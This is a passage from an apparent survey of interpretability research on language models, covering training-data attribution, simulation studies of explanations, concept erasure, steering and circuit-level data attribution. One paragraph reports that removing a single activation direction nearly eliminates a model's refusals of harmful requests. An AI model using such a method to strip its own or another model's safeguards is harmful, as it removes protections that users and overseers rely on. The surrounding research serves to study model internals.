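Their main test is whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. For each test text, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and fitted a simple model to 80% of the pairs. The model used the difference between method A's scores for the two documents to predict which one method B ranked higher. They measured accuracy on the remaining 20%, where guessing would score 0.5.

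Methods of the same kind often predicted one another with an accuracy above 0.75. For methods of different kinds, accuracy exceeded 0.65 only when one was a word-overlap method and the other an embedding method. These patterns were similar across base models, but agreement between methods of the same kind sometimes depended on the task. On general instructions, for example, a gradient method adjusted for the optimizer and one adjusted for curvature predicted each other with an accuracy of only 0.56, 11 to 20 percentage points lower than on the other tasks.

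High accuracy doesn't always mean that two methods rank documents alike. The predictor has only one adjustable weight, so it can either keep method A's order or reverse it. An accuracy of 0.75 can therefore mean that method B puts 75% of the pairs in the *opposite* order. This may explain why the curvature-adjusted method and the other gradient methods predicted one another well even though the average correlation between their full rankings was negligible. If they had agreed on 75% of pairs for every text, Kendall's τ, one of the correlation measures used, would have been about 0.5. An average near zero suggests that the order was reversed for some texts.

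Schoenegger and Roth also read examples to see why the methods differed. Keyword search often picked documents that shared a standard instruction or prompt template. Gradients and embeddings were more likely to group documents by the kind of reply, sometimes putting refusals of unsafe requests together with statements of the model's knowledge cut-off date.

The low agreement shows that methods of different kinds are not interchangeable. It also casts doubt on using keyword search to choose candidates for a gradient method, as Grosse and colleagues did. But the comparison includes no retraining, so it cannot show which method is right, and Schoenegger and Roth do not claim to judge quality. Methods can also agree and be wrong, since keyword search and embeddings would both overrate each copy of the software licence.

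### When a simple search is enough

Jiao and colleagues compared methods on three practical tasks: tracing facts, finding unsafe training examples and choosing training data.

In earlier tests of fact tracing, keyword search (BM25) often beat gradient methods because the supporting documents shared distinctive words with the answer. DATE-LM removes this advantage by changing names in those documents, for example by replacing "Microsoft" with "Google". The next table shows the share of supporting documents that each method ranked in its top 50.

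| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 31% | 24% | 31% |
| Similar activations | 38% | 55% | 63% |
| Similar gradients | 49% | 58% | 63% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 47% | 49% | – |

Keyword search missed most of the supporting documents but usually ranked at least one near the top, so it may be enough for a user who wants a single source for a fact. With the largest model, comparing activations worked as well as comparing gradients.

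For the second task, the researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, activation similarity scored 0.99 with Llama 3.1 8B, and the best gradient method, LESS, scored 0.63. When the harmless data included safe refusals of unsafe requests, these scores fell to 0.59 and 0.37, because the methods failed to separate the refusals from the unsafe examples they resembled. The score for WildGuard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

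The third task was to choose data that would improve a model. For a model with a billion weights, keyword search and gradient similarity both led to an average test score of 50.3% late in training, compared with 49.8% for random data, but selecting data by gradient similarity and training on it took 11 times as much computation. Data chosen by a classifier for educational text led to a slightly higher score, 50.6%. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, data chosen by gradient similarity led to lower scores than the average of three random selections on all three target tests.

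These results show which method is useful for a task, but most don't measure influence, since a document can state a fact without being where the model learned it. Jiao and colleagues did retrain some models without the documents that attribution methods ranked highest, and report that the models became safer or changed their factual answers.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested influence estimates mainly by retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on data in which half the examples contained harmful content, such as bad medical advice, and had a language model rate how "evil" the resulting model was. Then they removed the examples with the highest influence scores, trained again and compared the ratings. The best method estimated each example's influence on a concept vector for "evil" instead of on a single answer. A much simpler method, which only measured how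 far each example's activations pointed along that vector, often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions.

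## Whether explanations help people predict a model

An explanation can be accurate without enabling readers to predict what the model will do next. Researchers use simulation studies to test whether explanations help. In these studies, people, or language models standing in for them, read explanations and then predict the model's answers.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's answer to a new input. A recruiter might study a screening model's decisions on sixteen applicants, along with explanations, and then predict its decision on a seventeenth. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees one input, the model's answer and an explanation, and predicts the answer to an altered version of that input. The recruiter might read why the model rejected an applicant with four years of experience and no degree, then predict whether it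 would accept her if she had five years of experience.

People can often predict a model fairly well without any explanation, so the usual measure is the gain in accuracy when explanations are added. Suppose recruiters predict 70% of the decisions correctly without explanations and 82% with them. The gain is 12 percentage points. It could not have been more than 30, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the gain by this maximum:

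normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Here the normalised gain is 0.12/0.30 = 0.4, which means that the explanations removed 40% of the recruiters' mistakes. A negative value would mean that the explanations misled the recruiters. The measure becomes erratic when people already predict well without explanations. If they were right 98% of the time, one more percentage point would count as a normalised gain of 0.5.

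### Five methods tested on students

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared five types of explanation in tests with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers. One of the two models classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year.

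- LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's answers on altered versions of an input, and shows the five most important words or fields with their weights.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as "the text contains this word", under which the model will very probably give the same answer.
- Decision Boundary gives a counterfactual explanation and the steps that lead to it from the original input.
- Prototype shows the most similar of a set of typical cases, and the features that make it similar.
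- Composite combines all four.

The students first predicted without explanations, then saw the explanations and answered the same questions again. In the forward test, the explanations accompanied sixteen study examples, which the students could not look at while predicting. The next table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns group the answers by type of data, and the last two by type of test.

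| Method | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant, those for LIME on the income data and for Prototype in counterfactual simulation. Hase and Bansal conclude that only LIME on tabular data produced a definite improvement across both tests. Combining the explanations produced no clear improvement.

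The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so a method that improved accuracy by five points could easily have appeared not to help. The two positive results are also uncertain, because about one of the twenty comparisons would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped.

The Prototype method replaces the model's final layer with one that classifies each input by its closest prototype. The students who saw prototypes were therefore apparently predicting a different model, one built to decide in the way the explanation describes. Their improvement does not show that showing people similar cases would help them predict an ordinary model.

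One test item shows why a counterfactual explanation may not help people predict the effect of a different edit. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but classified an altered version, with a "teary" film "vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Even with explanations, only 7 of 13 participants' predictions were right. Anchor's rule depended on the word "bittersweet", which was no longer there. Decision Boundary showed another edit that changed the classification to negative, with "sappy" instead of "bittersweet", but it was hard to tell whether the two edits were alike in the ways that affected the model's classification.

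The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model gave its answer. Composite and LIME got the highest ratings, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted the students' accuracy. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Satisfaction ratings, like those for iFlip's counterfactuals, are therefore a poor substitute for a simulation test.

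Both models predate today's language models, and neither could write an explanation of its own. One was a recurrent network that read single sentences, and the other had two layers of 50 units.

### People reading GPT-4's explanations

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth showed 28 student volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version of each question. The students predicted first without an explanation and then with one, which GPT-4 had written either as reasoning before its answer or as a justification after it.

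GPT-4 said no when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. Its explanation mentioned shape and weight, but also that Oscars have a different purpose and would probably get damaged. An altered question asked about Oscars modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. To predict GPT-4's answer to it, a reader has to guess which of these reasons was decisive.

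With explanations, the students' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose most, from 76% to 82%, on questions altered by adding relevant facts. When the alteration reversed an assumption in the original question, as with the Oscars, accuracy was 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

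The students also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that also applied to the new question, but could mislead when they contained a convincing detail that did not determine the new answer. For example, one student read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

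Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models, which seemed to benefit far more than the students. With explanations, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by about 30 points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15. However, the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the students always had to choose. In one typical condition, GPT-3.5 attempted 57% of the questions without explanations and 91% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. If each declined question had been scored as a coin toss, the gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33.

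The models were also poor stand-ins for the students. Their predictions matched the students' only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered, so a gain measured with models as readers is weak evidence of a gain for people.

### Language models as readers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used only language models as readers, but on a much larger scale. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model gave a yes-or-no judgment about a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and explained it. Five models, four of them among the 18, then predicted the first model's judgment on a similar case. Except for the moral dilemmas, the similar case was a real one from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which avoided odd combinations like "devoid events".

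Explanations made predictions more accurate for all 18 models. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of 35%. Across the models, this gain ranged from 11% to 37%. It was smaller for cases further from the original input, which fits the idea that an explanation describes the model's behaviour near that input.

Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The average normalised gain was 43% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where the explanations of six smaller models made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's normalised gain on the dilemmas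 was −30%.

About nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The average normalised gain fell from 30–36%, depending on the model family, to 28–33%. The researchers treat this difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But because most of the gain remained, a predictor seems to benefit from almost any competent account of why someone would give that answer.

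Explanations also made the predictors less likely to expect a different answer when the model's answer stayed the same. The predictors made this mistake in 17–39% of such cases without explanations and 12–20% with them. The two strongest predictors made it least often and gained only about 5 points in accuracy from explanations, compared with 11 to 12 for the other three. People who don't tend to make this mistake might also gain less.

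### Comparing forms of explanation

None of these studies gave the same readers counterfactual, concept-based and example-based explanations of a current language model. None tested whether seeing influential training documents helps people predict a model. A few other studies compare some of these types of explanation, but mostly for different purposes.

In *Beyond Attribution*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) compared three ways to explain an image classifier through concepts, which here are the objects in the picture. The first gives each concept an importance score. The second lists concepts whose presence is enough to keep the answer the same (a sufficient condition), and the third describes changes to the concepts that would alter it (a counterfactual). Eighteen graduate students saw a picture, the classifier's answer and an explanation. They then looked at five edited versions of the picture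 and predicted whether the classifier's answer would be the same or, in a separate task, whether it would be different.

| Question | Explanation | "Yes" answers | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the answer be the same? | Concept scores | 57.0% | 63.9% |
| Will the answer be the same? | Sufficient conditions | 60.0% | 72.0% |
| Will the answer be different? | Concept scores | 29.3% | 82.8% |
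| Will the answer be different? | Counterfactuals | 36.1% | 97.0% |

The counterfactuals did well, but the last column leaves out every "no" answer. A student who said "yes" only when certain could score 97% and still miss many changes. The study reports no results without explanations, so it doesn't show how much either form helped. It also paired each new form with the question that form is designed to answer.

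For text classifiers, Liu and colleagues ran only automatic tests, in which a program applied the explanation to altered texts and predicted whether the classifier's answer would stay the same. Concept scores alone gave the right prediction for 82–87% of texts, and all three forms together for 87–93%. The students in Hase and Bansal's study got no such clear benefit from combined explanations. This may be because a program can apply every part of a long explanation, while a person has to remember it and decide which part is relevant.

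In a loan study, people found counterfactuals harder to understand but may have made better decisions with them. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications. Participants had no AI help, an AI recommendation alone, or a recommendation with an explanation based on examples, features, rules or counterfactuals. When the AI was right, counterfactuals increased reliance on it and reduced mental effort. Cau and Spano say in their abstract that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, but in their introduction they say only that counterfactuals potentially did.

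These participants were judging loans rather than predicting what the AI would do, and the experiments that tested concept bottlenecks as decision aids have the same limitation. Still, the low ratings for understandability suggest that asking people which form of explanation they find clearest is a risky way to choose one.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) also compares types of explanation, in this case those written by people, by the model under test and by another model. The researchers included the explanations in worked examples in the prompt and measured whether the model then answered more questions correctly. On classification tasks it often did, and explanations by another model were competitive with those by people. The study did not test whether the explanations help anyone predict the model.

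### Can people predict a model without understanding it?

Counterfactual simulation looks like a direct test of understanding if understanding a model means being able to say what it would have done in different circumstances. But people can also score well on it without understanding the model.

People might predict a model's outputs by rote. A recruiter who has memorised the decisions on sixteen applicants can repeat them without knowing the rule. Hase and Bansal therefore tested students on inputs that were not among the explained examples. They also measured how well students predicted after seeing the same examples without explanations. This design can't fully separate the effect of explanations from the effect of practice, because the second round also gave students another look at the examples and questions. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much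 practice helps. Since several methods produced almost no change, the effect of practice was probably small.

People might also predict a model's answers by assuming that it is right. The film review model was right 81% of the time, so anyone who could judge the reviews would have predicted about 81% of its answers on an ordinary sample. Hase and Bansal chose test items so that the model was wrong on half of them, which reduced the score for this strategy to 50%. In the counterfactual test, they also chose edits so that half of them changed the model's answer, so students could not succeed by always predicting the original answer.

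Hong and Roth did not balance their altered questions in this way. Depending on how the questions were written, the model's answer changed for 35–53% of them, so always predicting that the answer would stay the same would have scored roughly 47–65%. The students scored 61% without explanations, which is within this range. Balancing is harder with a more accurate model, because there are fewer mistakes to choose from.

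Some explanations give away the answer. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability, so someone who sees a LIME explanation of an input no longer has to predict the model's answer to it. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same inputs for explanation and prediction. Using separate inputs prevents this, but counterfactual explanations need a further precaution. If a recruiter has read that an applicant would have been accepted with a degree, the recruiter can answer a question about that change by repeating the explanation. Asking about five years of experience instead tests whether the recruiter has learned anything about the model's rule.

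Fourth, an explanation may help for reasons unrelated to its content. Swapping explanations can reveal this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced a model's explanations with those of unrelated models. Dhaini and colleagues attached explanations to the wrong examples, and the models retained part of their performance, which suggests that some of the benefit did not depend on example-specific content. A similar swap would be useful in a study with people.

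Readers' own knowledge is harder to control for. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* discusses a case from an earlier study in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The reader must predict whether the model would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. This depends on what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. A reader who knows that a bill weighs 1 gram will probably predict the answer, but one who doesn't may fail despite understanding the explanation. Keeping the altered input close to the original reduces this problem.

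With realistic test cases, a reader can often predict correctly from the wrong rule, because features in real data tend to occur together. For example, a reader may think the screening model accepts people over thirty when it accepts people with experience, and still often make the right prediction. Artificial edits can separate age from experience, but in text they may produce sentences that nobody would write, so a thorough test would need both realistic and edited cases.

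A reader who understands a model well can still predict its answers wrongly, because some models answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated that a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would achieve a normalised gain of 78%, compared with the 36% achieved with explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

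## What each kind of explanation shows about a model's internals

People who can predict a model's answers know something about the function it computes, which maps inputs to answers. They may know nothing about its mechanism, the internal steps that produce an answer from an input. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the same distinction in cognitive science between explaining the abstract principles behind intelligent behaviour and explaining the mechanisms that make it possible.

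### Two models that always agree

Suppose the employer has two screening models. The first gives applicants one point for each year of experience and three points for a degree, and accepts anyone who scores at least 6. The second looks up each applicant in a table with 82 rows, one for each combination of years of experience (a whole number from 0 to 40) and degree (yes or no). A developer filled in each row with "accept" or "reject" by running the first model on that combination.

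Both models have the same counterfactual explanations, and a degree has the same effect in both, for each applicant and on average, because the explanations and effects depend only on the models' answers. But the first model adds up points, while the second is a table with no weight of 3, score or threshold. These explanations therefore can't show whether the employer's model adds up points.

Anyone who can change the models' internals can tell them apart. Raising the threshold from 6 to 8 in the first model changes four answers, those for graduates with three or four years of experience and for other applicants with six or seven, whereas changing one row of the second model's table changes only one answer.

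In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argued more generally that two systems could respond identically to everything they encounter, and to everything they might have encountered, and still process information differently. One of his imaginary systems was a look-up table that mimicked his aunt Bertha's conversation.

### What testing many inputs can rule out

Tests on inputs can still rule out every mechanism that computes a different function. An employer who checks all 82 combinations knows that the model does not give two points for a degree and that the table has no wrong rows. A single counterfactual rules out far less, because many functions change their answer between the same two inputs.

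Nobody can test a language model on every input, but the number of possible inputs is evidence that the model doesn't store a separate answer for each one. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are more than 10⁸⁹⁵ possible texts of 200 words, and no model has nearly enough weights to store that many answers. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) uses the laws of physics to calculate that a machine with stored replies could keep up a conversation for a few seconds at most, according to a summary by the same author, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

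Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that tests on unfamiliar inputs make it implausible, in some cases, that a language model works by storing patterns from its training data and retrieving them. In one of his examples, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules. At its best, it made legal moves 99.99% of the time. They then trained it on data that left out a quarter of the game's possible continuations, and it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary games.

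His second example is less clear-cut. A language model saw 60 colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. The researchers then rotated the colours, which gave each code an unfamiliar name but preserved the relations between colours. The model scored 36% on this version, compared with 13% when codes and names were matched at random. It had therefore picked up something about how colours relate to one another, though it was still wrong most of the time.

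Some critics suggest that language models are fuzzy tables, which can handle inputs they haven't stored. A translation program that has stored "kitten" could match the new word "kitty" to it, because the two share pairs of letters, and answer "chaton". Yetman replies that such a program does more than retrieve answers, because it compares features of its inputs with stored features. This supports his claim that language models use internal representations. But it doesn't show which calculation a particular model performs, since fuzzy matching and a more general rule could both translate "kitty" correctly.

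### Networks that reach the same answers differently

Real networks also use different algorithms to reach the same answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Small changes to the starting weights or training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms from the same training data. Some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

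He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small networks to read six binary digits and report after each one whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find out which internal units carried the answer, the researchers replaced some units' activations with those from a different input and checked whether the network then gave the answer for that input. In 10 of the networks, replacing two units was enough to produce that answer more than 90% of the time. Another 19 needed three units, and one needed four.

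The researchers also studied how three language models from one family recall the capitals of countries. All three were at least 99.9% accurate. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, two attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions) were enough to carry the answer, while the smaller and larger models each needed three. The three models agree on the tested questions but may differ on other inputs, so they are not perfect counterparts of the two screening models.

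A pair of artificial networks in the same study comes closer to being indistinguishable from inputs and outputs alone. One network contains loops and the other is a simple chain, but both have the same probability of each output for each input, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output could tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The two networks match only if the experimenter reads the output after a fixed delay, so a different kind of measurement could also distinguish them.

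### A property can be present without being used

Some concept-based methods examine a model's activations directly, but finding information there doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose the adding model computes a second number, which is 1 for women and 0 for men, and no later step uses it. A classifier trained on the activations could identify every applicant's gender, even though changing the number would not change any decision.

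A language model is likely to encode an applicant's gender even if its hiring decisions ignore it, for example because gender helps it choose the right pronouns when it writes about the applicant. Yetman compares such unused information to what a map of Toronto reveals about the ink available at the printing works, which a traveller doesn't use when navigating by the map. He therefore counts an internal state as representing a feature only if it also plays a causal role in behaviour related to that feature.

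Harding's earlier definition of representation requires the model to use the information for a particular task. Yetman objects that this makes representations too narrow to explain behaviour across tasks. But the narrower test is the right one for an applicant who wants to know why a model rejected her, because a model that uses gender to choose pronouns might still ignore it when choosing candidates.

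### What erasing a property can show

Concept erasure does test use, but a changed answer may be due to something else that the erasure removed.

This can go badly wrong in the original screening model, whose only activation is the applicant's score. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of men and women, and the men average 5.5 points and the women 4.5 because the men have more experience. A classifier can then guess gender from the score somewhat better than chance. To prevent this, the erasure method LEACE would multiply every score by one number and add another, chosen so that men and women have the same average. That requires multiplying by zero, so every applicant gets the overall average of 5 and the model rejects them all. Erasing gender has greatly changed the model's answers, although the model never used gender. A language model has thousands of activations at each layer, so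 erasure usually preserves more of the correlated information, though not all of it.

Erasure can also miss a concept that the model uses, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the concept is irrelevant. LEACE guarantees only that no weighted sum of the activations reveals the concept, and later layers might still recover it with more complicated calculations. If the researcher erased the concept at only one position in the text, later layers might also get it from another position.

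A test is stronger if it adds information as well as removing it. He and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that controls whether a model refuses a request. In the five models that refused most of the harmful requests, removing one direction cut refusals from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction to harmless requests made the models refuse at least 94.5% of them. This opposite effect would be hard to explain if removal had merely damaged the models.

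### When a push along a direction changes the output

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, analysed why some directions that represent a concept affect the output and others don't. They derived a formula for how much a small movement v in the activations changes the total probability of words associated with the concept:

change ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

Jv lists how the movement changes the model's score for every possible next token, and r is 1 for tokens associated with the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

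The first factor, capacity, is the size of the movement's effect on the scores. The second, responsiveness, is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the current probability that the model mentions the concept. It is largest when P is 50% and small when P is near 0% or 100%. The third, alignment, is high if the movement raises the scores of the concept's tokens relative to other tokens, and negative if it lowers them relative to other tokens.

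The formula can also describe a hiring decision if "accept" is the only marked token. Suppose the movement raises the score for "accept" by 0.1 and changes nothing else. If the model gives "accept" a probability of 50%, this rises by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 1% rises by only about 0.1 points. The same movement can therefore sway the decision on a borderline applicant while making almost no difference to one the model is very unlikely to accept.

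Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using passages of web text. They compared the top and bottom quarters of cases for each factor. The effect on the concept's words was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, moving towards a concept could make its words *less* likely.

The effect of an intervention also depends on its position in the text. In one example, the prompt says that Box A is blue and Box B is green, then asks for the colour of Box A. Pushing the activations towards "green" at the final word changed the answer less than pushing them at the earlier word "green". The final position had more than three times the capacity of the earlier one, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88.

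Directions that detect a concept well do not necessarily affect the model's output. Shafran and Geva trained classifiers to recognise concepts using only high-capacity directions. These classifiers had a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary classifiers. But steering the model along their directions scored 17–118% higher for concept expression and fluency than steering along those of ordinary classifiers, depending on the model. Much of what an ordinary classifier detects may therefore have little influence on what the model writes.

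If pushing a model's activations along a direction doesn't change the output on one text, that is weak evidence that the direction has no effect on the model's output, because the same push might work on another text. A successful push shows that the direction *can* affect the output, but not how much it matters in normal use, since an experimenter can push the activations further than any real text would.

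### Automatic descriptions of internal components

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys attempts to use a language model to name what each part of a model responds to. In the best-known method, GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate a neuron (one of the numbers computed inside a layer) and describes what they have in common, such as "legal clauses".

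To check a description, a second language model uses it to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each token of a new text. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. In the study that introduced this test, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored at least 0.8. Scores are low partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so no short description fits it. Instead of neurons, many researchers now describe features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split activations into a much larger set of features, with only a few active at once.

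High scores are ambiguous too. The model that makes the predictions is opaque, so it may succeed through its own skill at spotting patterns. Descriptions also tend to be too broad. More importantly, most tests check only which texts activate a component, so even an accurate description may concern information that the model encodes but doesn't use. Feldhus and Kopf consider intervention tests the most rigorous. In these, an evaluator artificially activates a component and checks whether the output changes as the description predicts.

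### What influence reveals about mechanism

Influence functions use a model's internals, since their formula includes its weights. But the result describes how the model learned, not the steps it takes to produce the answer.

The two screening models also illustrate this. The developer fitted the adding model to old hiring decisions, then used its answers to fill in the other model's table. If removing one old decision would have raised the adding model's threshold, it would also have changed the corresponding rows of the table. That decision has the same influence on both models' answers, even though one model gets them by adding and the other looks them up.

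The pattern of influence can still give a clue to how a model works. Removing one past case could change the adding model's answers for several kinds of applicant, whereas if the developer had copied each row of the table from a single past case, removing that case would affect only one row. Ruis and colleagues found the wider pattern for questions about slopes, but this doesn't show which steps the model uses to calculate a slope.

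### Tracing an attention head to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) combined influence functions with circuit analysis in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They studied two kinds of attention head with known functions. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, and induction heads continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Zorald Pfaff" and later "Zorald", an induction head makes "Pfaff" more likely to come next.

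This method changes the usual influence formula by replacing the loss on a test text with a measure of how well an attention head performs its function, and by including only that head's weights. The resulting score estimates how much a training sample strengthened or weakened the head.

The researchers tested these scores by retraining four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights. They selected the highest-scoring samples, up to 10%, from the part of training in which the heads form. In some runs they kept the model from learning from these samples, and in others they repeated them. They used the same random seeds and data order as in the original training. Excluding the samples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little or no effect.

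The most influential samples for induction heads were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and database records. One contained only the letters "Aczg" repeated many times. This fits what induction heads do, since they continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text, and repetitive text has many of these.

The interventions also affected in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. The researchers measured it by comparing the model's error at the 500th token with its average error over the first 50. In-context learning worsened when they held back the induction heads and improved when they strengthened them. They present this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge possible hidden confounders. The researchers intervened on the data, not on the heads, so repetitive text might also teach other parts of the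 model to use context.

The influential samples were necessary only for the timing of the induction heads' development, although the researchers describe them as necessary for the heads to develop. The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the interventions. They continued to strengthen even when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples during the critical period.

In another experiment, a language model extracted patterns from 2,000 influential samples and wrote programs to generate similar text. Adding this text to the training data raised the induction-head score by 10–16% in all four models by the end of the period studied. The largest model's score rose from 0.508 to 0.558 with patterns found using the smallest model, but only to 0.521 with patterns found using the largest model itself. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that the influence of whole formats varies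 less between training runs than the influence of individual passages.

Chen and colleagues also applied the method to OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, but they only inspected the influential samples and did not retrain these models. The scores leave out indirect influence. An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so a sample that strengthened only the earlier head could have improved the induction head's performance, but the scores would not include this effect.

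## Whether one kind of explanation can replace another

Chen, Luo and Pan combined influence functions with circuit analysis, two methods that researchers usually apply separately. If methods can merge like this, perhaps counterfactual, concept-based and example-based explanations could too, or one of them could do the work of the rest. The argument against this has three premises:

1. Each kind of explanation varies something different. Counterfactual explanations vary the wording of an input, concept-based explanations vary a concept, and influential examples show the effect of varying the training data.
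2. Knowing the effect of one of these changes does not settle the effects of the others.
3. People need to know more than one of these effects.

If all three are true, the kinds are complementary and none can replace another. There is an objection to each premise.

### Shared techniques

In the position paper *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that methods for scoring input features, training data and internal components mostly use the same techniques. One technique is to remove a word, a training example or a neuron's activation and see what changes. Another is to compute gradients. A third is to fit a weighted sum to the model's behaviour, as LIME does for words and datamodels do for training examples. Because datamodels vary the training data, they need many newly trained models instead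 of many altered texts.

These similarities can suggest new methods. For example, Zhang, Han and colleagues list methods that use the Hessian to score input features and training data, but none to score components. They also consider the view that the three fields should continue to develop separately, and concede that a data attribution method is easier to compare with other ways of selecting data than with a method for scoring words.

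However, people can use the same technique to answer different questions. The screening model accepts an applicant if her score minus the threshold is at least zero. The gradient of this difference is 1 with respect to her years of experience and −1 with respect to the threshold. She could change only her experience, and the first number means that another year of it would bring her one point closer to acceptance. The second means that a threshold one point higher would have left her one point further from acceptance, which is a step towards explaining how the training data affected her result.

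Zhang, Han and colleagues call the different scores complementary. In their example, feature scores show no sign that a prediction relies on sensitive features, but component scores reveal neurons that encode biased patterns. The example supports their point only if those neurons affect the prediction. Their comparison has no separate category for concepts.

### When an example does a counterfactual's work

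Matching is harder to reconcile with the view that each kind of explanation has its own use. In LIBERTy, existing texts gave better estimates of concept effects overall than texts a language model had rewritten for that purpose.

Real cases can also serve as counterfactual explanations. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies, calls these native counterfactuals. For the applicant with four years of experience and no degree, the employer could search its files for the most similar person whom the model accepts. Suppose that person has seven years of experience and no degree. Their file is a valid and natural counterfactual, but it isn't minimal, because six years would have been enough, and it reveals a real person's history.

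One method can replace another without changing the question, as in both cases here, where an example replaces a written text. The file shows that seven years would have been enough, but it doesn't show whether that person's application influenced the model.

### The same model from different data

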